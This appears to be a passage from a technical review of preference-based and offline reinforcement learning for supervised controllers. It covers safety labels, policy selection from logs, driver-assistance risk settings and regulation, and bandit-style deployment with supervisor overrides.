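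Real choices are not perfectly consistent, so the usual approach estimates how likely each choice is. The Bradley–Terry model, which Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, use as their starting point, gives the probability of preferring A to B as

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{U(A)}}{e^{U(A)}+e^{U(B)}}$$

where U is the value the person places on each option. A computer then searches for the attitude that makes the recorded choices most likely.

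Different attitudes can lead to the same choice. A person with *m* = 2.25 is indifferent between the two controllers above. A person who weighs gains and losses equally but treats the 5 per cent chance of a jam as 10 per cent is indifferent too, since 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 48 also equals 6. Accurate information about how often jams happen might change the second person's mind but not the first's. To tell the two people apart, the developer has to vary the size of the loss and its probability separately.

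Another approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers what people value from behaviour they demonstrate. Basu and colleagues advise against relying on demonstrations for self-driving cars, because people can show how they drive but perhaps not how they want to be driven. An algorithm that recovered a driver's attitude to risk perfectly could still make the car drive too aggressively for that person as a passenger.

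### Pooling bold and cautious judges

Developers often fit one model to the choices of many judges. Suppose 60 of 100 judges prefer a fast turn to a slow one, and the other 40 think the fast turn is dangerous. The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes with a small difference in value, ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41. The difference would be the same if all 100 judges were nearly indifferent and 60 happened to pick the fast turn. The model can't distinguish disagreement from indifference, and a policy trained to maximise its values would take the fast turn for everyone.

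Averaging the judges' strictness may produce a compromise that is nobody's first choice. In the recalculated HalfCheetah rankings, a supervisor who deducts 2 points per disagreement prefers the penalty λ = 1, and one who deducts 30 prefers λ = 10. At their average deduction of 16, λ = 5 ranks first. By each supervisor's own scoring, λ = 5 falls about 300 points below the lenient supervisor's first choice and about 80 below the strict one's, out of several thousand, so both could probably accept it.

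Some compromises are worse than either extreme. When a light turns yellow, a bold passenger may want the car to carry on and a cautious one may want it to stop. If the car averages these preferences, it slows down and enters the junction late, which suits neither passenger.

### Asking about safety separately

An overall preference mixes how well a policy does its task with how dangerous it is. Gong and colleagues collect the two judgements separately. Judges compare pairs of short recorded clips by how well each does the task, and also label every clip safe or unsafe. Their method, PreSa, trains a policy directly on both kinds of label:

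$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P_\pi(\sigma^+\succ\sigma^-)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[p(y\mid\sigma;\pi)\big]\ge\delta$$

Here σ⁺ is the preferred clip in a pair, σ⁻ is the other one, and y is the safety label of a clip σ. A policy's score for a clip depends on how much more likely it is to take the clip's actions than a starting policy that copies the data. The objective favours policies that score preferred clips higher. The constraint requires them to score safe clips above average and unsafe clips below it, and a larger δ makes the constraint stricter. On a simulated drone task, raising δ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72 times the allowed limit, while the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54 on a scale where 1 is the best in the data.

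Most of the feedback was simulated. A program generated preferences and safety labels for 10,000 pairs of clips per task from the recorded rewards and costs of a public benchmark. The main competitor, Safe RLHF, first learns separate models of reward and cost from human feedback, and then trains a policy on them. Gong and colleagues also tested plain copying of complete runs that met the cost limit, which requires knowing the true costs. Each cell gives average reward and cost, with a cost of 1 at the limit:

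| Tasks | PreSa | Safe RLHF | Copying safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 in SafetyGym (simulated robots) | 0.25 / 1.23 | 0.32 / 1.70 | 0.34 / 0.75 |
| 8 in BulletGym (simulated robots) | 0.41 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 1.49 | 0.52 / 0.82 |
| 9 in MetaDrive (simulated driving) | 0.32 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 1.25 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| Tasks within the limit, of 38 | 31 | 12 | 31 |

PreSa kept far more tasks within the limit than Safe RLHF but earned less reward. Copying safe runs did as well as PreSa on safety and earned more reward on both sets of robot tasks, so PreSa is most useful where nobody has recorded the true costs.

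Errors in preference labels and safety labels have different effects. On the drone task, reversing 30 per cent of the preference labels cut the reward from 0.54 to 0.18, but the policy stayed within the limit. Reversing 30 per cent of the safety labels raised the cost from 0.72 to 1.41 and left the reward slightly higher. A developer with a limited budget for careful labelling might therefore spend more of it on the safety labels.

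Gong and colleagues also collected real human feedback on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. People then judged drives by the trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 87 per cent of PreSa's intersection drives and 83 per cent of its U-turns as safe, compared with 80 and 73 per cent for a policy trained on overall preferences and 70 and 55 per cent for Safe RLHF. Each figure comes from 30 drives, ten in each of three training runs, so the gap between 87 and 80 per cent is about two drives. PreSa was also trained on more information per pair, two safety labels as well as a preference, which may explain some of its advantage.

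Even with separate labels, people can disagree about how much danger is too much. In the data for one task, where a simulated ball has to run, the program labelled 4,045 of 20,000 clips safe under a strict cost limit and 8,010 under a lenient one. A strict judge and a lenient judge could disagree on about a fifth of the clips, and pooling their labels would hide that disagreement, just as pooling preferences does.

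PREFINE applies safety preferences to a policy that already earns high rewards. Verma and colleagues trained a policy to imitate high-reward runs, whether or not they were safe, then adjusted it using 100 safe runs and 20 unsafe ones. In each recorded state, training compares the logged action with one from the current policy. It makes the logged action more likely if it came from a safe run and less likely if it came from an unsafe one. Some of these comparisons are wrong, because the policy's action is not always more dangerous than the one from a safe run. Another term in the training objective keeps the policy close to the safe runs, and without it the policy's return fell sharply.

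Averaging the published results over the 12 simulated tasks gives these figures:

| Method | Reward | Cost (limit = 1) | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.87 | 5.65 | 0 |
| Copying safe runs | 0.57 | 2.14 | 6 |
| Preferences without the copying term (PPL) | 0.44 | 0.96 | 7 |
| SafeDICE (imitation that steers away from unsafe runs) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 10 |
| CPQ (lower Q-values for unsafe actions) | 0.15 | 0.59 | 10 |
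| PREFINE | 0.65 | 0.36 | 11 |

PREFINE had the lowest average cost and lost the least reward, but its reward still fell by about a quarter, so the description of its performance as "expert-level" is too generous. Some loss was probably unavoidable, since several of the tasks reward a robot for running fast and penalise it for exceeding a speed limit. No people took part in the experiment. Verma and colleagues derived the preferences from recorded costs, so the results show that the method can follow consistent safety judgements. Human judgements may be much less consistent.

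### Risks to people outside the car

A driver's taste for speed also affects people who had no part in the choice, and whose objections the online score doesn't count.

In *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025), some participants who drove near automated cars called them aggressive or reckless. Several reacted by leaving more space or waiting for the automated car to move first. The study was small, but it suggests that a bold policy can make nearby drivers more cautious.

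Some cars now let the driver choose how boldly the software drives. In October 2025, Tesla added a "Mad Max" profile to its driver-assistance system. The profile drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing "Hurry" setting, according to the release note quoted in SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*. The US road safety regulator asked Tesla for information and said that the driver remains fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, as Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About 'Mad Max' Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports. The regulator was already investigating 58 reports of traffic-safety problems, including 14 crashes, but those reports concern the system as a whole and don't show that the new profile is more dangerous.

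European regulators have restricted this choice. Drivers there could let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent, or 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. At that speed a car has 2.25 times the kinetic energy it would have at 30 km/h. According to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, argued that the setting breaks a United Nations rule against letting drivers set a default speed above the limit.

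On 3 November 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority announced that it had approved a version that caps the margin at 10 per cent and resets it to zero whenever the car starts (Tesla Mag, *De +50 % à +10 %*, 2026). The cap lowers the top speed in a 30 km/h zone to 33 km/h. Drivers can still choose a bolder or gentler setting, but only within a limit that authorities set on behalf of everyone else. Authorities disagree about that limit, and Lautier's *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* reports that Sweden wants no margin.

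## Predicting the best model from the data alone

A developer who has trained policies at several constraint strengths would like to choose which one to deploy without running any of them first. This choice can matter as much as the training method. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers 114 datasets, reports that the settings can change which method appears best.

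The online score combines environment return with the disagreement count. Researchers have many methods, known together as *off-policy evaluation*, for estimating return from a log, but far fewer for estimating disagreement.

### Why held-out data is not enough

A held-out month of the junction's log covers only the states that the old timetable led to. It also lacks the labels that supervised learning relies on, because no entry contains a correct Q-value. Each entry records one reward and one next state, and what happened afterwards depended on the old timetable rather than the candidate policy.

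The developer could use the held-out month to check how well each candidate predicts the recorded phases. But that test measures imitation, so the candidate with the strictest constraint would tend to score best whether or not the timetable was good.

### The policy's own Q-values

Training already produces an estimate of each policy's value, so the method that needs the least extra computation is to average the Q-values over the starting states and pick the policy with the highest average. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on simulated robots with 256 policies per task. The policies came from three algorithms: plain copying, weighted copying and an unconstrained method. Nearly all the estimates were too high, with the smallest errors for copying and the largest for the unconstrained method. On the humanoid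 robot tasks, the unconstrained method appeared to produce the best policy but actually produced the worst.

Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value tends to favor overestimated policies, just as choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to favor overestimated actions. CQL distorts the estimates in the other direction, because a stronger penalty lowers the Q-values. Q-values from policies trained with different constraint strengths therefore differ partly because of the penalties.

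Picking the policy with the highest Q-value did badly on two of Li and colleagues' four tasks, but researchers still use similar rules. *From Observation to Intervention* ranks its bus-holding policies by their average Q-value at the end of training. In its simulations, the policies that learned nothing useful seem to have had low Q-values, so the rule may at least screen out complete failures.

### Reweighting recorded episodes

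Importance sampling uses the returns that recorded episodes actually earned. It gives more weight to episodes whose actions the candidate would have been likely to take:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)G_i$$

Here π is the candidate policy, π_b is the behaviour policy, and G_i is the return of episode *i*. If the candidate always picks the same phase in a given state, and the behaviour policy picked that phase 80 per cent of the time, about 11 per cent of ten-decision episodes match the candidate throughout. Each of those gets a weight of 9.3, and the others get zero. With 50 decisions, only about one episode in 70,000 matches, so the estimate might depend on a single episode.

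The method is right on average, but its variance grows exponentially with the length of the episode (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*). It also requires the behaviour policy to have had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. A fixed timetable fails this condition for any candidate that departs from it, because it never takes the actions on which they differ.

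Two common variants reduce the variance. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which introduces some bias. Doubly robust methods combine the weights with estimated Q-values, so they depend less on a few heavily weighted episodes.

### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a new set of Q-values for a candidate while keeping its policy fixed. For each log entry, the target is

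$$r+\gamma Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

In the first junction example, the reward was 0.85 and the best next action had an estimated value of 8.0, which gave a target of 8.05. If the candidate chooses a next action valued at 7.6, the FQE target is 0.85 + 0.9 × 7.6 = 7.69. This formula has no maximum, so training doesn't select new overestimates at every step.

The candidate may still favour an action because a few lucky entries inflated its estimated value, and those entries will inflate FQE's estimate as well. Paine and colleagues used the same data for training and evaluation, yet FQE greatly reduced the overestimation on all their tasks. They could rank policies reliably and select ones close to the best by choosing the training algorithm and the estimator carefully. Some of these tasks involved camera images and robots with dozens of joints, so this is strong evidence that evaluation can work.

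However, policies trained to stay close to the data were easier to rank, and estimates for unconstrained policies remained the furthest from their true values.

FQE also has its own hyperparameters, such as network size and learning rate. Liu, Zhao and colleagues ask, if evaluation methods are used to tune the training algorithms, "who tunes their hyperparameters?" In their preliminary tests, FQE often diverged on policies trained with CQL, the algorithm that Li and colleagues used.

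### Running candidates in a learned simulator

A developer can also train a model of the environment and run each candidate inside it. Recent robotics models generate video of what would happen after each action. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that one such model correctly ranked eight versions of a robot policy, although its predicted success rates were too low. The model in *PrimeSim* (2026) also ranked eight policies correctly, and its predicted success rates were within 7 points of those in a conventional simulator.

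Other models make larger errors. A competing model tested in *PrimeSim* underrated the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 points. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes models that showed failed grasps as successful, which makes weak policies look better than they are. *BWM* (2026) compares six models on the same five policies, and the models' correlations with the benchmark's results range from 0.48 to 0.99.

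These tests are probably easier than choosing a constraint strength. The eight policies in *PrimeSim* had success rates from 29 to 85 per cent, whereas the returns of Li and colleagues' four penalised Hopper policies differed by only about 4 per cent. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 with real-world success for six policies, but its model received the action sequences from matched real sessions, so the policies had already been run. Before deployment, a policy has to choose each action from the model's output, as in *PrimeSim*, and small errors can build up.

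Success rates also leave out how a policy fails. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) lists the policies' risk profile among the things a simulator should preserve, but its main measure is still the correlation between predicted and real success.

### Checking the Bellman equation

Correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, so a developer might pick the candidate that violates it least. The *Bellman error* is the average squared gap between a Q-value and its expected target. The log doesn't contain the expected target, only the one that chance happened to produce. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, show what happens when a developer squares the observed gap instead:

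$$\text{observed squared error}=\text{Bellman error}+\text{variance of the target}$$

The variance depends on the candidate's own Q-values, so it can change the ranking. Suppose an episode has two steps. The first earns nothing and leads with equal probability to a quiet junction, where the final reward is 20, or a busy one, where it is 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step is worth 9. Candidate A has every value right, while candidate B is wrong about both final steps:

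| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value of the first step | 9 | 9 |
| Q-value of the final step, quiet / busy | 20 / 0 | 15 / 5 |
| Observed squared error per episode | 81 | 45.25 |
| Bellman error per episode | 0 | 25 |

B wins on the observed error because its values for the two junctions are closer together, which reduces the variance of the target.

van der Laan and colleagues avoid the problem by multiplying each observed gap by the difference between two candidates' Q-values and averaging the products. Without the squaring, the effects of chance cancel. In the example, A's average is 0 and B's is 25 per episode, so A wins. With more candidates, the method compares every pair and chooses the one whose worst result is smallest, after subtracting a penalty that allows for imperfect candidates.

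Choosing a policy by its Bellman error can select a worse one, even when the error is computed exactly. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of multiplying every correct Q-value by 100. The Bellman error becomes enormous, but the best action in each state stays the same, so the policy is still optimal. A developer who chose by Bellman error would reject these Q-values in favour of slightly noisy ones that lead to worse actions. This matters for CQL because it deliberately changes the Q-values.

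Results with Bellman errors are mixed. Paine and colleagues found that the observed Bellman error did clearly worse than their other measures. Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report good results on Atari games with a more careful method that needs no tuning. On tasks with continuous actions, where the Q-values were poorer, they had to combine the method with off-policy evaluation.

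### Why choosing can be as hard as estimating

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, picking the best policy is no easier than estimating each policy's value, even though the developer needs only their order. They require a selection method to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best candidate's.

Accurate value estimates are enough to select a near-best policy, because if every estimate is within ε/2 of the true value, the policy with the highest estimate is within ε of the best. The harder part of the proof shows how to use a reliable selection method to estimate a policy's value.

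Suppose a policy's value could be anywhere from 0 to 100 and is actually 60. The developer adds a new starting state with two options. One gives a fixed reward and ends the episode, and the other gives no reward and starts the original task under the unknown policy. The developer knows how these options work, so they can add them to the log without collecting new experience.

A selection method can estimate a policy's value by choosing between the policy and a fixed payment. Suppose the value is between 0 and 100. If the method picks the policy over a payment of 50, the policy must be worth at least about 50. If it then picks a payment of 75 over the policy, the policy is worth at most about 75. It picks the payment again at 62.5 and the policy at 56.25. Each choice halves the range, so after seven choices the range is less than one point wide. The selection method may be wrong by up to ε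 when the options are close, but the final estimate can still be accurate to within 1.5ε.

A method that could always choose well from little data would therefore also give good estimates from little data. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible in general. With A actions and H steps, both problems can require at least

$$\tilde\Omega\!\left(\frac{A^{H-1}}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

episodes, where the symbol Ω̃ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. The difficult case resembles a combination lock. At each step, only the action that the behaviour policy chooses least often leads onward, and the only reward comes at the end. With four actions and ten steps, even a log of random choices would reach the end in only about one episode in a million. Without such episodes, nobody can tell whether the policy that opens the lock earns a large reward or a small one.

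Few real tasks are this extreme, and some assumptions avoid the exponential requirement. FQE can work with a reasonable amount of data if the log covers the states and actions that all the candidates would reach, and if its network can represent their values. Selection by Bellman error also needs data covering an optimal policy, and at least one candidate with nearly correct Q-values. The chosen policy's value is then below the best by at most

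$$2H\sqrt{C(\varepsilon_{\text{sub}}+\varepsilon_{\text{est}})}$$

C caps how much more often these policies may visit any state-action pair than the pair appears in the log. ε_sub is the smallest Bellman error among the candidates, and ε_est is the error in measuring it. For H = 100, C = 4 and a combined error of 0.0001, the limit is 4 points. More data for selection reduces ε_est but not ε_sub, so it can't make up for a poor candidate set.

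### Ninety policies on two Atari games

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues also tested how well FQE ranks policies on ordinary benchmark data from the Atari games Seaquest and Breakout. They report using 90 CQL policies that differed in training length and constraint strength, although the settings they list give only 60 combinations. They evaluated each policy with five datasets.

Kendall's rank correlation between the performance estimated by fitted Q evaluation (FQE) and true performance was 0.12 on Seaquest and 0.02 on Breakout. This coefficient is the share of model pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. If there were no ties, FQE ranked about 56 per cent of pairs correctly on Seaquest and 51 per cent on Breakout, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. The coefficients pool results from all five datasets, so differences between datasets may have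 lowered them.

Neither FQE nor the researchers' own method, identifiable Bellman error selection (IBES), consistently chose better policies than random selection. IBES trains a separate network to predict the Bellman error, and a developer can tune that network on held-out data because its targets are fixed. Among Breakout policies from early in training, IBES tended to select the least trained, because their small Q-values led to small Bellman errors.

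Both methods did better on two simple control tasks, Cartpole and Acrobot, where the researchers collected the selection data by running a mixture of all 90 candidates. With enough of this data, FQE usually selected a good policy. Using FQE to shortlist ten policies and IBES to pick one of them was more consistent than using either method alone. These tests confirm that coverage matters, but a developer who could run every candidate to collect such data could measure their returns directly.

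### Requiring a lower bound before deployment

Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, recommend keeping the current controller until there is good evidence that a new policy is better. They draw 2,000 random samples from the test episodes, each as large as the original set and with repeats allowed, and estimate the policy's value from each one. They take the 100th lowest estimate as a lower bound, which should be too high only about 5 per cent of the time. If the old timetable earns 850 and a candidate has an estimated return of 900 with a lower bound of 830, they would keep the old timetable because the lower bound is below 850.

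On two simple simulated tasks, lower bounds from a learned model and a doubly robust estimator identified policies that were better than the existing controller. On Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, they identified a better unconstrained policy in the fourth round of training, with 280 new test episodes per round. Weighted importance sampling never identified a better policy on either task. Its bounds for the unconstrained Mountain Car policy were wrong by an average of 49 points, compared with 8 for the learned model. A bound that is far too low reduces the risk of adopting a bad policy, but it can keep a worse controller in use indefinitely.

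On hospital records of sepsis patients, the doubly robust bound eventually rose above the value of the clinicians' treatment, but the bounds from the other two estimators did not. Nobody could check which estimator was right without treating patients. Abdelwahed and colleagues also used the same test patients in every round, which they acknowledge weakens the stated confidence.

If a developer compares 20 candidates, each with an independent 95 per cent bound, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one bound is too high. Raising the confidence level of each bound to 99.75 per cent reduces that chance to about 5 per cent, but it also makes improvements harder to detect.

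Resampling can't add outcomes that aren't in the log. If every severely ill patient in the log was treated, none of the 2,000 samples will include an untreated one. The estimates for withholding treatment from such patients could then agree closely and still be wrong.

### The missing record of objections

Even a perfect estimate of return would leave half the online score unknown. It would rate Li and colleagues' HalfCheetah policies with no penalty almost the same as those with the lightest penalty, although the supervisor disagreed with the no-penalty policies more than four times as often.

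To count disagreements, the developer needs to know what the supervisor would do in each state the policy reaches. An ordinary log records only what the person or program in control did. If the supervisor was in control, the developer can compare each candidate's actions with the supervisor's, but only in the recorded states. Otherwise, the log may contain no information about the supervisor's preferences.

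Return can be a poor substitute for human judgement. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) studied four people with Parkinson's disease who received electrical brain stimulation under six policies. The environment reward penalised abnormal brain activity and strong stimulation. The human score combined each patient's satisfaction rating with measures of hand movement and tremor. The rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.6 to 0.09, so the reward was not a reliable guide to which policy suited a patient. These figures are imprecise because each patient had only six policies, all of which clinicians had screened for safety.

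Gao and colleagues could estimate the human scores of new policies because the logs contained scores for old ones. They divided each session's score among its steps and then applied ordinary off-policy evaluation. They also tested this method on a tutoring system with records from 1,288 students, using improvement in exam results as the human score. With importance sampling, the method raised the rank correlation for four new policies from at most 0.47 to 0.8, but it did not pick a better policy.

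Other kinds of feedback can serve the same purpose. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) uses people's rankings of several responses to estimate how often a different language model's first response would be their favourite. For a controller under supervision, a useful log would contain:

- the action the policy proposed, even if the supervisor replaced it;
- the action the supervisor preferred, including at steps where they did not object;
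- whether the supervisor was watching, so that nobody mistakes inattention for approval;
- who the supervisor was, and the reason for any objection.

Recording the supervisor's preferred action in a state is especially useful because the developer can then check whether any candidate would disagree with the supervisor there, even if nobody has tried the candidate's action. FQE can then estimate a candidate's total disagreements by adding one for each disagreement instead of adding up rewards. The estimate still depends on coverage, because the candidate may reach states where nobody recorded a preference.

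Li and colleagues log overrides to retrain a policy, but they record too little to predict how the supervisor would judge a different one. Each entry contains the state, the supervisor's action, the reward and the next state, but not the action that the supervisor rejected. They record only strong disagreements, to keep the log small, and clear it after each round of training. Without the steps where the supervisor was content, nobody can use the log to estimate how often the supervisor would object to another policy. A team preparing its first supervised deployment has no overrides yet.

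## Choosing and correcting a model during deployment

Once a policy is in use, the team can measure how much reward it earns and how often the supervisor objects, which they could not learn from the log. Each measurement requires letting the policy control a real system for an episode, even if the policy turns out to be poor.

The team can try several policies in turn and keep the best one. This suits tasks with many short episodes, where one bad episode does little harm. If the supervisor accepts the recorded behaviour and wants to move away from it gradually, the team can instead train a single policy with an adjustable constraint and let the supervisor loosen the constraint. The supervisor can also override the policy, and the team can retrain it on those corrections. This requires a supervisor who can step in quickly and knows a better action.

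### Trying several policies in turn

Statisticians call the problem of choosing which policy to deploy in each episode a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler facing several machines has to find out which pays best, and every pull costs money. A team that always deploys the policy with the best average so far may abandon a good policy after one unlucky episode, while a team that divides the episodes equally uses most of them on inferior policies.

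Li and colleagues use a standard compromise, the upper-confidence-bound rule:

1. Deploy every policy in the candidate set for one episode and record its online score.
2. Give each policy an index, $\hat S_i + \beta\sqrt{1/n_i}$, where Ŝ is its average score so far and n is the number of episodes it has run.
3. Deploy the policy with the highest index for the next episode, update its average, and return to step 2.

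The second part of the index is a bonus for policies with few trials. With β = 1, the value Li and colleagues chose, the bonus is 1 after one episode, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. A larger β means more experimenting.

They tested the rule on the five CQL policies from each of their four tasks. They compared it with deploying the policy that had the highest Q-value and with picking a policy at random. The scores for these three methods are averages over the last ten episodes of five runs:

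| Task | Highest Q-value | Random choice | Upper confidence bound | Best single policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Hopper | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Walker2d | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Traffic light | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The rule came close to the best policy within about 100 episodes on every task. Choosing by Q-value worked perfectly on Hopper, but on HalfCheetah it apparently selected the unconstrained policy, since there were 554 disagreements per episode.

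### What the search costs

Because these averages cover only the last ten episodes, they leave out what the search cost. The published scores allow a rough estimate for HalfCheetah. The rule always picks the highest index, so over time it brings all the indices to about the same level. After 100 episodes that level is about 1.09, and each policy has run about 1/(1.09 − S)² times, where S is its score:

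| Constraint strength λ (larger is stricter) | Score | Episodes out of 100 | Total score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 3 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 27 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 34 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 27 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 9 | 1.44 |

The search loses about 3.9 points compared with running the best policy every time. Deploying the policy with the highest Q-value for all 100 episodes would lose about 46 points, and choosing at random would lose about 14. The rule spends most of its episodes on three policies that are almost equally good, so failing to separate them loses very little. On Hopper, however, the policy with the highest Q-value was already the best, and searching loses about six points by the same kind of estimate.

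The estimate doesn't account for chance variation between episodes or for how long they take. If an episode is a morning at the junction, 100 episodes take more than three months.

The rule gives the unconstrained policy only three episodes, but they are unavoidable. If the rule takes the policies in the order Li and colleagues list them, the unconstrained policy controls the 1st, 16th and 53rd episodes. The supervisor would object to its actions about 560 times in each. In the textbook version of the rule, the bonus grows slowly with the total number of episodes, so the rule never stops testing any policy. Li and colleagues omit this growth, so in their version the unconstrained HalfCheetah policy would run at most five times, however long the deployment lasted.

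A smaller β reduces the exposure further. At β = 0.2, the unconstrained policy would run once, the strictest policy twice and the best one about 59 times. But a small bonus makes it easier to discard a good policy after a bad start. On Walker2d, a single episode's score seems to vary by about a quarter of a point, which is more than the whole bonus at β = 0.2.

Removing doubtful policies before the search begins is safer. It also lowers the guaranteed limit on the total loss, which, with a suitable β, grows roughly with √(NK), where N is the number of policies and K the number of episodes. On these four tasks, the team could have removed the unconstrained policy without losing anything, since it scored lowest on each one.

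### Rationing the experiments

A *conservative bandit* limits how much the team can lose while it searches. The team names a policy it trusts, such as the old timetable, and decides what share of that policy's score it is willing to give up. Before each episode, the method checks whether the running total would stay above the agreed level even if the experimental policy did as badly as the evidence so far allows. If not, it runs the trusted policy instead.

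Suppose the old timetable scores 0.80 each morning, the city will accept a loss of 10 per cent, and an untried policy might score zero. After nine mornings, the timetable has scored 7.2 points. If an experiment on the tenth morning scores zero, the total is still 7.2, exactly 90 per cent of the 8.0 that the timetable would have scored. The city can therefore run its first experiment on the tenth morning, but must then wait until the timetable has built up enough margin for another.

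This limits the total loss, but any one morning can still go badly. A limit on the average loss is therefore the wrong safeguard if one bad episode could kill someone. The online score can also fall below zero when the supervisor objects often, so a careful team would assume a lower worst-case score and wait longer.

### When early results mislead

More testing can temporarily lead to a worse choice of policy. Jackson and colleagues used ReBRAC to train many policies on data from a half-trained hopping robot, then ranked them by average return. A cluster of *distractor policies* had a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum. The researchers then simulated a bandit algorithm's first pass, in which it tried each policy for one episode. The more policies it had tried, the more likely it was to pick a distractor as the best.

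An invented example shows why. Four steady policies score 80 in every episode. Four distractors score 95 in a third of their episodes and 65 in the rest, averaging 75. After one episode with a randomly chosen policy, the chance of preferring a distractor is 50 per cent. After one episode with each of the eight, the chance is 80 per cent, because one distractor scoring 95 beats all the steady policies. The expected score of the preferred policy falls from 77.5 to 76. Further episodes reveal the distractors' true averages.

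Adding candidate policies deepens the dip, as Jackson and colleagues also found, because each one is another chance for a lucky result. They recommend limiting the number of policies to suit the number of test episodes available. A risk-averse supervisor has another reason to avoid distractors, because they can perform poorly in the episodes between their occasional successes.

The number of tests also affects which training method is better. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, calculated the expected return if a team tests a given number of randomly chosen policies and keeps the best. On one set of Hopper data, plain copying narrowly beat CQL for up to four tests. With one test, copying earned 1,794 and CQL 1,773. With 30 tests, CQL reached 2,832, while copying had only three settings to try and stopped at 2,179. They assume that a test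 reveals a policy's true average, so a team that runs only one episode per policy would need more tests to do as well.

Testing only a few policies can still improve the choice a lot. If someone picked two of the five HalfCheetah policies at random, measured both accurately and kept the better one, the expected score would be about 0.89, compared with 0.79 for one policy picked at random.

### When the task has changed since the recording

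The bandit rule relies on a policy's past scores to predict its future ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only fixed environments and supervisors. At a real junction, a new shopping centre might double the traffic on the side road, and the policy that best fitted last year's log might no longer be the right one.

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this situation. The researchers trained models of the environment on recorded data, as MOPO does. They then trained a range of policies, from optimistic ones that pursue the highest predicted reward to pessimistic ones that stay where the models are most certain. When the task was the same as in the recordings, the most pessimistic policy earned the most reward. When the researchers raised gravity and friction, added noise and changed the reward, the most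 optimistic policy adapted best. This reversal also appeared in four controlled tests with different robots and data.

A pessimistic policy keeps to situations where the old models were certain, which helps only while those models still match the world. The optimistic policy may have done better because it tried more actions that were missing from the recordings. This is one of the few results in which a policy close to the reward-pursuing kind clearly performs better, although its advantage came from further training in the new environment.

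Since the team may not know in advance whether the task has changed, the researchers' method, HiP3, keeps several policies and chooses among them at every step. For each policy, it predicts the next reward from the current state with a linear formula. It adds a bonus for states unlike those in which that policy has already run, executes the policy with the highest total, and goes on training only that policy. After 100,000 steps in the environment, the average scores over 12 datasets on the D4RL scale were:

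| Method | Same task | Changed task |
|---|---|---|
| HiP3 | 88.6 | 77.3 |
| MBPO (learns a model from scratch, without recorded data) | 71.9 | 59.4 |
| Cal-QL (CQL adapted for further training) | 65.7 | 44.3 |
| AWAC (weighted imitation) | 59.6 | 44.9 |

MBPO did better than the two methods that started from recorded data, so part of HiP3's lead probably comes from using a learned model. A closer comparison was between HiP3 and the same method without its pool of policies. HiP3 had a higher average on all 12 changed tasks.

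HiP3 still performs worse for a while when it begins training in the new environment. It also runs every policy once, for up to 500 steps, to choose its candidates, and the researchers don't count these steps in the 100,000. When they replaced these runs with fitted Q evaluation on recorded data, the average score on four changed tasks fell only from 82.1 to 78.4. None of the experiments included a supervisor. A supervisor would probably find a controller that can switch policies at every step harder to anticipate than one that follows a single policy.

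### Dividing the budget between testing and training

A team with a limited number of episodes can use them to compare policies or to improve one. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, gave each strategy 160,000 steps and 16 candidate policies. A score of 100 meant the best policy obtainable with perfect foresight.

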